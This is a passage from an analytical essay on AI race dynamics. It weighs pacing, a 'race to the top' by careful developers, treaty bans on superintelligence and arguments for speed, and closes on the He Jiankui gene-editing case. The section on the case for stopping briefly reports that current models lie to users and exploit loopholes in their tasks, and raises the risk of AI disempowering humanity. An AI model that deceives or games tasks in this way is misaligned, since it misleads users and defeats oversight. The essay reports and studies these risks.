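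Even successful cooperation between the firms may not be cautious. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, for some values in the middle range, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. The example with a 10% hazard satisfies their conditions. This arrangement would be stable and profitable but would still expose everyone else to the danger.

The model has only two firms, and a third would also have to find pacing worthwhile. In the model, safety work advances at speed g whatever the firms do. If safety researchers learn mainly by studying the newest systems, slower development could reduce g, and pacing would then be worth less than the formula gives. But g could rise if a pause frees chips and staff for safety work.

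### When the firms disagree about the danger

Both firms in the model know and agree on how great the hazard is. Real developers have to estimate it, and Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019 that there might be little consensus on whether a given AI system was likely to be unsafe. They expected this disagreement to damage cooperation. A company that sees little danger has less reason to match a rival's caution. The more worried company then expects to be let down, and expects more harm if that happens.

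Suppose that firm A estimates the hazard at 10% and firm B at 2%, with the other numbers unchanged. The average estimate, 6%, is high enough to favor pacing, but B acts on its own estimate and races, like the less worried rival in the earlier payoff tables.

If the two are level, A's best reply is to race too, even if it puts the hazard at 50%. In the model, the danger depends only on the most capable technology that exists. B will build that technology anyway, so a pause by A costs A profit and makes nobody safer. This result is worse than the one in the earlier table with L = 12, where a second reckless actor added to the danger, so a frightened actor stayed careful. Which model fits AI better depends on whether each developer's systems add a separate danger or most of the danger comes from the most advanced system. If A were ahead and put the hazard above 15%, it would gain by slowing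 down for as long as its lead lasted.

Agreeing about the danger does not help if both firms underestimate it. If both put the hazard at 2% when it is really 10%, both race, each convinced that racing is the better choice.

Askell and colleagues suggest correcting false beliefs about the risks and making it widely known when rivals share a concern. The second may be easier, because experience is a poor guide to the size of a rare danger. Suppose an observer thinks hazards of 2% and 10% equally likely, and five years of racing then pass without a disaster. The chance of this is 90% under the lower hazard and 61% under the higher one, so the observer should favour the lower one by only about 60 to 40. If the true hazard is 10%, even that small shift is in the wrong direction. Observers could learn more from a smaller accident. In Tan's model a warning shot does not slow the race by itself,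 but here an accident that raised B's estimate from 2% to above 5% would allow the two firms to pace, though they might still go on racing.

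## The case for careful developers who stay at the frontier

A company worried about a technology's dangers may gain nothing by pausing alone if its rival will race regardless. It can instead stay in the race and try to change how the others behave. Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, has followed this strategy since its founding.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes careful development at the frontier as a middle way. He argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to build carefully, succeed commercially and get AI companies to compete on safety. Amodei calls this a race to the top, in which a careful and successful company pushes its rivals to adopt its safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he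 added that the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

The strategy depends partly on the claim that others will build the technology anyway. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful of them "would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer study safety. Amodei also claims that a careful company makes its rivals safer, so that the total risk from AI is lower than if the company did not exist.

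He needs both claims, because even a careful newcomer adds some danger. Suppose that four developers each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, independently of one another, and that a careful newcomer has a 2% chance. These invented numbers show what has to happen for the newcomer to help.

| Case | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| Four ordinary developers | 18.5% |
| The careful one joins and the four do not change | 20.2% |
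| The careful one joins and the four fall to 4% each | 16.8% |
| The careful one joins and the four hurry, rising to 6% each | 23.5% |
| The careful one takes the place of one of the four | 16.0% |

If the newcomer adds to the field, it has to bring each rival's risk below about 4.5% to offset its own, but if it takes the place of a less careful company, it helps even if it influences no other company. Amodei expects a further benefit that isn't in the table, because carefully built AI could be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

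### How one company could change the others

A rival can copy a published safety method without paying for the research behind it. In a February 2026 review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) gives the example of classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic improved its classifiers to meet its own rules on chemical and biological weapons, and some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the latest version of the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick on these subjects without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

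Amodei also thinks that safety researchers need powerful models to study. Slowing down in 2023 made little sense to him, because he thought working on the models of that time was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but a weaker reason for their employer to build those models, since another developer could give the researchers access.

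Amodei's main example of influence comes from hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many came because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks those candidates to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. In the earlier payoff tables, this would lower the payoff from recklessness, because a company that neglects X loses scarce researchers.

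The evidence for this is Amodei's own account, and he does not name a practice or a company. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes the mechanism but pointed out in December 2026 that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to cite the practice whether or not they care about it. Rivals may then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. The pressure works as long as rivals believe recruits care, but it could fade if they learned otherwise.

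Customers can reward or punish a developer's caution. Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it refused demands from the Pentagon, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cites the news site Axios. That suggests that some people reward a public stand, but a few days of downloads are little evidence of whether they would pay for slower, better-tested products. However, Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei said competitors sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

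A practice can also spread until lawmakers require it. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with such frameworks by early 2026 and say the frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky explains that this route works because, in the current political climate, it is much easier for lawmakers to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet.

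For the same reason, the route can achieve only so much. Karnofsky writes that much of the content of these laws amounts to having a policy of this kind, and legislators have not come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause in defined circumstances. Companies can also follow a competitor that weakens its commitments. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in the 2026 revision, and Williams and Freund worry that others will use this as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding the new reports and public goals that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

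### Spending a lead

A careful company that is ahead can use its lead to take more time on safety. If it is four months ahead of the next developer, and that developer keeps up its speed, the company can pause for four months before it loses first place. But if the safety work needed before the next model takes twelve months, the company would finish it eight months behind.

Instead of pausing for four months, a company with a four-month lead could develop at two-thirds of its usual speed for a year. It would use up the same lead but make eight months' worth of progress. This helps with safety work that can be done during development, but not with work that must be finished before development continues. Either way, the company would reach the next dangerous step at the same time as its rival, and would have to get ahead again before it could take more time.

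Leads among frontier developers seem to be short. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. In September, he described gaining an extra "year or two" for alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. By his estimate, that is longer than any single company's lead. If all the American developers slowed down together, they could also use their lead over China, but even that would barely reach the lower end of his range. This is one reason he also wants coordination between companies and governments.

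Even a developer with a short lead can delay a release briefly without falling behind. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but withheld them from general release until June, while it strengthened safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei said this probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

However, somebody has to build up the lead first. In his November essay, Amodei calls this "a real tension" because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic has handled the tension imperfectly but that its record supports the strategy overall. In a footnote, he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. A company could therefore give up first place and keep some of its influence, and whether the extra acceleration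 is worthwhile depends heavily on how much it would keep.

### What critics say, and the replies

Some critics object that Anthropic's main effect is to add a competitor. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more competitors usually increase the danger. A commenter in the forum thread *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* argues that even a company that cares nothing about catastrophe has reasons to delay a release, such as bugs and security holes, but that another serious rival makes it more willing to ship early. The commenter thinks the effect on the pace of AI is real but not very large. A harsher critic, whose charges appear in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that they would release only "second-best" models. The company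 later released models that it described as advancing the frontier.

Defenders can reply that the frontier is now crowded. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four frontier models in about a month while Anthropic was delaying its next training run in the autumn of 2026. This makes it more plausible that others would keep building frontier models if Anthropic left. But founding the company may still have been a mistake, because an additional competitor probably adds more pressure when there are few of them. A critic can therefore regret that Anthropic exists and still doubt that closing it now would slow anyone down.

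Mowshowitz objects that the "top" is still too low, because he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He argues that by racing towards both superintelligence and better practices, the company leads its rivals to do the same, which is a bad trade if the practices will not be good enough. He also sees no explanation for Amodei's belief that Anthropic would notice if it could not build AI safely, and would then stop.

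Karnofsky values partial reductions in risk and does not claim that voluntary policies can make it very low. He rejects the view that disaster is almost certain unless developers adopt dramatically better safeguards than anyone plans. If each added safeguard removes some of the danger, competition that spreads even mediocre safeguards still helps. But if the danger stays high until safeguards pass a demanding threshold, rivals who copy mediocre ones gain almost nothing, and everyone reaches the dangerous systems sooner.

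The practices that spread may also be the ones that burden developers least. Karnofsky hopes that companies will do more and more risk-reducing things "that don't slow them down", so that regulators can later require them. Such measures may be useful, but they demand so little that adopting them shows little about how cautious a company is. Anthropic found its existing safeguards against biological misuse affordable, but warned that more demanding ones might be impossible without collective action. Under its new policy, it promises to try to match a rival's more effective safeguards if it can do so at similar cost, but it will adopt many of the most demanding measures only if others do or if it has a clear lead. If every developer had the same policy, easy improvements would spread quickly, but when no company had a clear lead, none would be the first to adopt a demanding one.

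This objection is weaker than it looks in one respect, because safeguards can become easier to adopt. The classifiers at first required new research and the cooperation of many departments, and they annoyed customers whose harmless requests they blocked. Once a company has solved such problems and published the solutions, the next company has less work to do. But research can't make a safeguard easier to adopt when the difficulty is the delay itself.

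Finally, any developer, even a careless one, can say that others will build the technology anyway. If five companies all say it, each is one of the "others" that the remaining four cite. Each may sincerely believe it is the safest, and this same belief gives Tan's rival states an extra reason to hurry. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI pressed Anthropic on this in October 2026. He listed nine of its actions, including vast purchases of computing power, a chip design team and changes to its safety commitments. According to the Chinese news site Phoenix (2026), he argued that Anthropic's staff would have treated the same actions by OpenAI as proof of recklessness.

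Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. This is the right kind of reply, since a careless company can make the same argument but would not give up months of lead to support it. But it persuades only people who can see the sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date of the training run that the company delayed in November, so its own documents are the only evidence of the delay.

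### What would count as evidence

The clearest evidence for the race to the top would be a rival adopting a careful company's practice when no law requires it and the practice slows the rival down or costs it money. The safety frameworks meet only part of this standard. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted theirs before the laws existed, but publishing a framework takes fairly little time or money. They may also have been responding partly to the same proposal as Anthropic, rather than only to Anthropic's example, since Karnofsky had worked with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to develop and pitch the idea in 2023.

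The classifiers are better evidence because they cost money to run and turn away some legitimate users. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access to a developer, would be better still. Anthropic promised to admit them and OpenAI matched the promise, but Mowshowitz reports that the developers have not given full access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

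Delay sets a developer back more than any other safety practice, and it is also the practice with the least evidence that rivals imitate it. Hours after Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had put off its next training run by at least six weeks, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). That proposal commits them to little until somebody enacts it. OpenAI had also halted a model's release in September, but KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes that to concerns among OpenAI's own researchers, which would make the halt cautious but not an imitation of anyone. A matching delay by a rival with no recent safety concerns of its own would be much stronger evidence. If rivals instead kept their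 own schedules and used Anthropic's delays to take its customers, that would count against the claim that they follow a careful developer's example.

How fast safety practices spread also matters, and *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) proposes comparing it with how fast capabilities spread. Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026, and by October, about eight months later, it was reporting that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Some safety practices have spread about as fast. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks like Anthropic's within a few months, and nine months after switching on its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, Anthropic reported that some other companies had similar classifiers. But such practices reduce the danger only if the companies that catch up in capability also adopt them.

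## The case for stopping and the case for speed

Slowing development makes sense only if the extra time improves safety enough to justify the wait. Two groups think it won't. The first thinks researchers need far more time than a slowdown would give them, and wants governments to ban the most dangerous systems. The second thinks waiting does more harm than it prevents, and wants developers to go faster.

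### Why some people want to stop

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, argue that superintelligence would cause human extinction if people built it with anything like current techniques and understanding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from the institute, describes a possible treaty to prevent this.

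The argument starts with training, which sets the numbers inside a model automatically. Nobody can give the model a goal by editing those numbers by hand. Scher and colleagues note that developers have not managed to stop existing models from lying to users, exploiting loopholes in their tasks or giving answers that safeguards should block. They think controlling a system that could disempower humanity would be far harder, and that a first failure might leave nobody able to correct it.

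On this view, a slower pace mostly delays the danger. If a company takes six years instead of three to build a superintelligence that it can't control, people gain three years. An advocate of pacing would answer that researchers might learn to control it in those three years. Scher and colleagues do think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. But nobody knows how long the problem will take to solve, so they would prepare for a halt of decades, which governments could end early. A safe path would in principle require waiting too, since it allows development no faster than progress on safety, but its advocates often propose delays no longer than the lead over a rival. Such a delay ends whether or not researchers have solved the problem.

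Someone who doesn't share Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of extinction, and thinks a safe outcome is 90% likely, could still support a ban. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, and that regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere demand strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

Unlike Joy's relinquishment, this ban would be temporary. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once alignment researchers had years of successes, experts agreed that their methods worked, and a globally monitored project could proceed carefully. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also concedes that no monitoring regime can last forever. One option it discusses is to make humans smarter, so that they have a better chance of solving the problem.

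A public statement from October 2025 is shorter and vaguer. The Future of Life Institute, the American nonprofit that organised it, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for doing so and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. The AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, but some signatories disagreed about what the statement called for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Daily Beast, but only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Russell's reading is compatible with a strict form of pacing.

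In a newer letter, computer scientists made a more modest request. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, more than 1,300 of them urged the American government in 2026 to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing frontier AI. Some people still want AI development to stop. In September 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that he did not believe AI could be safely scaled at all.

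### Whether a ban is easier to keep than a speed limit

Schelling gave much of the credit for nuclear restraint to the clear line between nuclear and other weapons. A ban could give AI a similar line. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists what a regulator would have to observe under several rules. To enforce a cap on the monthly hazard, outside assessors must estimate the hazard itself, and experts disagree widely about it. Inspectors enforcing a complete pause only need to check that nobody is using computing power to train or improve models.

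The draft treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, somewhat below the scale of several near-frontier models of 2025, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. A developer that exceeds the upper limit has broken the rule however careful it was, so nobody has to argue about its precautions. Stopping early also leaves less to police, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another.

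But a fixed limit on computation allows more capable systems as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today, and it would need no approval. Their proposed treaty would therefore also ban research into better methods, but it is much harder to tell permitted research from forbidden research than to tell a large training run from a small one. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that the restriction might have to be fairly broad within AI.

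The usual objection to a ban is that it rewards whoever breaks it. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that if superintelligence is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it. The objection has some merit. A cheat gains a month of lead for every month of work if everyone else has stopped, but only half a month if everyone else is obeying a speed limit of half the normal pace.

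How much a developer gains by cheating also depends on how long the cheating lasts. Suppose inspectors need three months to discover forbidden training under a ban, but a year to establish that a developer has exceeded a speed limit that halves the pace of development. The cheat then gains a three-month lead under the ban and a six-month lead under the speed limit. In this hypothetical case the ban is more stable, and it stays so as long as inspectors detect a breach of the ban more than twice as fast as a breach of the speed limit. If a small hidden project could evade them for years, the ban would be worse.

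The temptation to break a ban also depends on what people expect to gain by building superintelligence. Anyone convinced that it would kill its builder gains nothing by cheating, as in the earlier payoff table with L = 12. A ban based on this belief therefore needs enforcement mainly against people who think the danger is exaggerated, because they are the ones tempted to cheat.

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty might not hold, and that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a covert project and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. The treaty would let people keep existing chips so that everyone could go on using current AI, but a state that broke it would then need less time to build a dangerous system. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories, such a state might need a decade or more.

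Advocates of stopping agree with their critics that one country stopping alone achieves little, and estimate that the United States would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a prohibition, recommends conditional agreements so that no country falls behind by stopping first. Under such agreements, a country could still gain by secretly cheating later.

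Some critics also fear the power that such a regime would give governments. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could misuse chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers, but they think the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might control a working superintelligence.

### Grace's complaint

For years, many of the people who feared AI most didn't discuss slowing it down. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, described this as an error in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She had watched colleagues spend about fifteen years on the hope of designing a perfectly good superintelligence, while they dismissed the idea of persuading people to build more slowly as naive. She thought this was a double standard, because both projects were very hard and nobody had shown that the second was harder. She concluded that slowing some AI research was probably a good idea,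 and that people should think about it properly before giving up on it.

She also denied that valuable technologies are unstoppable, citing nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although infections killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Even without a ban, the economic pressure to develop a technology can be weak. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

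In Grace's account, restraint does not always need a world government either, because people also coordinate through stigma, professional norms and shared beliefs about what is harmful. For example, countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of humans, although it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. A small delay also has some value, but Grace thought that people often treated restraint as worthless if it could not last forever or could not stop every project.

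The strep A case shows that institutions can hold back something valuable, but it also supports the complaint of those who favor speed, because what was held back would have saved lives. Yudkowsky and Soares accept both points. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of their book's supplement, they say regulation essentially destroyed the American nuclear power industry, and that it would be absurd to obstruct medicine, housing and energy but not the technology that would actually kill everyone.

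Grace's examples show that societies can slow a profitable technology. But in most of them, including cloning and geoengineering, few people expected a year's delay to give a rival permanent dominance, unlike in the AI race. The examples are therefore weaker evidence about whether rivals would slow down when each feared losing everything.

### What delay costs

There is also a moral case for speed. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the American investor Marc Andreessen argues that any slowdown of AI will cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen argues more broadly for growth, on the grounds that small differences in growth rates compound until they outweigh almost everything else a government does. An economy that grows at 2% a year is about seven times as large after a century, compared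 with about nineteen times at 3%.

The argument from wealth is much stronger against a long ban than against the year or two that Amodei proposes. Suppose that advanced AI would raise annual growth from 2% to 3%. If it arrives two years late, the economy will be about 2% smaller from then on than it would have been without the delay, compared with about 25% smaller if it arrives thirty years late.

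Lives are a more serious matter. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, every year of delay costs 6 million lives, roughly the population of Denmark. But there are also about 8 billion people whom an extinction would kill. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.075 percentage points. Even if AI would prevent every death, the threshold would be only about 0.75 points. (Counting years of life would change these figures, since most of those who die in a given year are old, while a cure for ageing might give them many more years.)

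So this argument works only for people who think that the danger is very small or that delay would hardly reduce it. Andreessen thinks the danger is small. In another 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he wrote that it is a category error to think AI would decide to kill humanity.

Extra wealth can justify less risk than extra life. A person who already has 90% of the satisfaction that unlimited money could give should accept at most a 10% chance of death to get it. According to Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, the economist Chad Jones similarly concludes that people who dislike risk should not gamble on extinction for economic gain, even for infinite wealth, but might accept more risk if AI lengthened their lives. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that a sufficiently risk-averse society would tolerate very little extinction risk, however much AI accelerated growth.

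### Arriving first

Another argument for speed is that AI is dangerous, but it matters who wins the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made this argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. According to Faster, please!, he argues that the first power to reach superintelligence could gain a decisive military and economic advantage, and that an authoritarian winner, particularly China, would threaten humanity's future. He also warns that racing through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, would be extremely dangerous. His solution is a long lead, which would let the leading side slow down at the most dangerous point, as it couldn't if its rival were level with it.

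Moving faster now would leave time for caution later, but only if the rival doesn't speed up too. Suppose one side works 20% faster for five years. If its rival keeps to the old pace, the faster side ends a year ahead and can spend that year on safety. If the rival also speeds up by 20%, neither gains a lead, and both reach the dangerous stage about ten months sooner. Theft can also erase the lead, since a rival that steals a model gains the progress without doing the work. Aschenbrenner considers the AI companies' security dangerously inadequate, so his plan depends on better security as much as on speed.

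Grace (2023) objects in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that AI differs from a normal arms race, in which a side can pull ahead and win. The winner here may be the AI itself, and then it hardly matters which country built it. Aschenbrenner can answer that alignment is solvable and that a side with a long lead would have time to solve it. The winner's character matters enormously if he is right about that, and not at all if Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

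### Hurrying through the danger

Aschenbrenner also worked with the economist Philip Trammell on the most careful argument that speed can be safer. The argument applies to technology in general and does not depend on who wins the race.

Suppose that people face a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, and that it will take them 50 years to reach technology that makes them safe. Their chance of catastrophe on the way is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If they develop twice as fast and get there in 25 years, it is about 22%. If they stop where they are, the yearly risk never ends, and the chance of catastrophe reaches 63% after a century and over 99% after five centuries.

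*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) generalises this. In its first model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology (Gan's "state hazard"). Faster progress shortens the time at each level, so it lowers total risk even if the next level is more dangerous than the present one. If the hazard never falls towards zero, however, disaster is certain at any speed, and faster progress changes only when it happens.

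Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard should fall because safety is a luxury. Poor societies accept dangerous technologies because they badly need the output. As people grow richer, another unit of consumption matters less to them and their lives are worth more, so they give up more output for safety. The hazard first rises with technology and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found it in pollution.

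In their illustration, the hazard is now 0.1% a year and starts to fall in about 25 years, and civilisation has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology removes ten years of exposure, which raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. A one-off risk of about 1.1% from the leap itself would cancel this gain.

Such one-off risks are step hazard, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. The next table, again with invented numbers, divides the same journey into ten steps, each with its own chance of disaster.

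| Source of danger | Journey of 50 years | Journey of 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 39% | 22% |
| Ten steps at 4% each | 34% | 34% |
| Ten steps at 4% each, or 8% if hurried | 34% | 57% |
| 1% a year, and ten steps at 4% each | 60% | 48% |
| 1% a year, and ten steps at 4% each, or 8% if hurried | 60% | 66% |

If each step carries a fixed risk, speed doesn't change the total risk from the steps, just as waiting longer between shots doesn't make Russian roulette safer. Stopping does reduce the risk. A fixed step risk therefore favours a ban over a slower approach, which is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's position. Going slower helps only if preparation makes the steps safer. With both kinds of danger present, the slow journey in the table becomes the safer one once hurrying raises the risk of each step from 4% to more than about 6.4%.

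Trammell and Aschenbrenner express the same point with an exponent, ζ (zeta). In their model, the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the development time and multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ, so the accumulated hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). At ζ = 1 the two effects cancel. At ζ = 2 doubling the speed doubles the accumulated hazard, and at ζ = 0.5 it cuts it by 29%. If a government responds well, faster development can lower risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1, because the government spends more on safety as the danger grows.

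The conclusion can also reverse when safety depends on time passing. Suppose that a dangerous technology carries a 1% chance of disaster each year until a safety method is ready, and that the method will be ready in year 50 whatever anyone does. If the technology arrives in year 40, people face ten years of danger and a 10% chance of disaster. If developers work twice as fast and it arrives in year 20, they face thirty years of danger and a 26% chance. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme case, in which protection improves steadily with time and the world becomes more dangerous as technology advances. In that case, a fast enough acceleration reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. This reasoning applies whenever developers can hurry a technology but nobody can hurry the laws, institutions or experience that make it safe.

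Readers have taken more from this work than it supports. The business newsletter 2PM concluded in *Strategy* (2026) that speed is the only way to reduce exposure to danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) do say in the newer version of their paper that the safest rate of growth is "typically positive and may easily be high". But in the earlier version they warned that they were not arguing against regulating dangerous technologies, because speed helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. They added that if Andreessen is read as saying that society should never sacrifice much for safety, their paper does not support that view.

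Their hopeful result also assumes that a single planner chooses safety policy well, whereas rivals each choose their own. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, about an early draft by Aschenbrenner, a commenter objected that fear of conquest or competitive disadvantage can drive dangerous spending however rich people become. Two rich countries that fear each other may spend their wealth on the race. If so, growth will not reduce risk as the Kuznets curve predicts unless the rivalry is also addressed.

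### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement over whether to pace AI development or ban it depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Nobody has measured this, but Gan shows why it matters with a scenario in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months at full speed. By the end, safety knowledge has to reduce the hazard by a factor of about 57, or nearly six halvings, to keep it near 1% a month. If a developer put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them about 17. A rival needs about a year to catch up, so the developer has 30 months in total.

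If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both the limit on danger and the limit on delay. If it is somewhat more productive than that, a developer can do safety work first and then follow the usual path of development. In Gan's scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. These figures are based on one forecasting group's judgments. Even 8% is close to the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable, so agreeing about productivity would not resolve all of their disagreement with Amodei.

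Amodei and Scher and colleagues also disagree about whether AI can do the safety research. Amodei expects work on current models to be far more productive than earlier work. Scher and colleagues doubt that the first systems able to automate the research would be both capable enough to solve the problem and safe enough to trust with it. Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes people can build AI safely.

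The case for speed depends most on how much danger people face without advanced AI, because waiting prolongs their exposure to it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses an estimate of about 1 in 1,000 per century for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. In an illustration, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 0.1% a year for all human-made dangers, or almost 10% over a century. Even at the higher figure, a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. The 2022 paper puts the reduction at about 1%. If researchers would learn nothing during that year, the reduction would be zero and there would be no safety reason to wait.

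Finally, whether a ban is feasible depends on how small a project could build a dangerous system. Today a frontier developer needs thousands of specialised chips, as well as data centres that, as Persuasion notes, anyone can find in satellite images. If that remains true, a few governments could in principle stop everyone. If better methods eventually let a small group do the same work on ordinary computers, neither a ban nor a speed limit would stop the first group that ignored it.

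## What one reckless actor can undo

A single reckless actor can undo other people's caution by causing a disaster itself, or by getting so far ahead that careful rivals drop their caution to keep up. The best way to prevent either outcome depends partly on why the actor takes the risk.

A selfish actor understands the danger but accepts harm to other people for money, power or fame. A large enough penalty can outweigh those rewards. An optimist means well but underestimates the danger. Punishing accidents won't deter people who don't expect one, but hearing other people's judgements might correct their mistake. An actor who has fallen behind may judge the danger correctly and take the risk anyway, because being cautious seems certain to mean losing. Threats work badly on someone with little left to lose, so making defeat less harmful to them may help more.

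### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of the first babies with edited genomes. His team had fertilised eggs in a laboratory and used CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene that helps HIV enter human cells. The babies were twin girls born that autumn, and another woman gave birth to a third child with an edited genome in 2019.

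An edit to an embryo can pass to all later generations, and CRISPR-Cas9 was a crude tool for making one. It cuts both strands of the DNA, and several studies in human embryos found large unintended changes, possibly including the loss of a whole chromosome (Hunt, 2026, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*).

He Jiankui said he wanted to protect the girls from HIV, which their father carried. Many specialists replied that clinics could already prevent fathers from passing on the virus without gene editing, according to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*. But the court that tried him and two colleagues concluded that they had deliberately broken national rules "in pursuit of fame and wealth", China Daily reported.

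By his own account, He Jiankui was closer to an optimist than to a selfish actor. But an honest optimist has no reason to hide from people who might correct him. The court found that his team had forged ethical review documents and misled doctors into unknowingly implanting edited embryos. His university said it knew nothing of the work and that he had been on unpaid leave since February 2018. He had been in contact with other scientists, and it remains unclear how much any of them supported him, according to *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy*. The public learned of the experiment when a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found it in China's register of clinical trials, days before he planned to present it at a summit in Hong Kong.

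Within about a day, more than 100 Chinese researchers had signed a statement denouncing the experiment, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*. The summit's organisers judged such trials too risky for now but wanted scientists to define a responsible path towards them. Emmanuelle Charpentier, who later shared a Nobel Prize for developing CRISPR, joined others in calling for a moratorium on heritable editing, as *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts.

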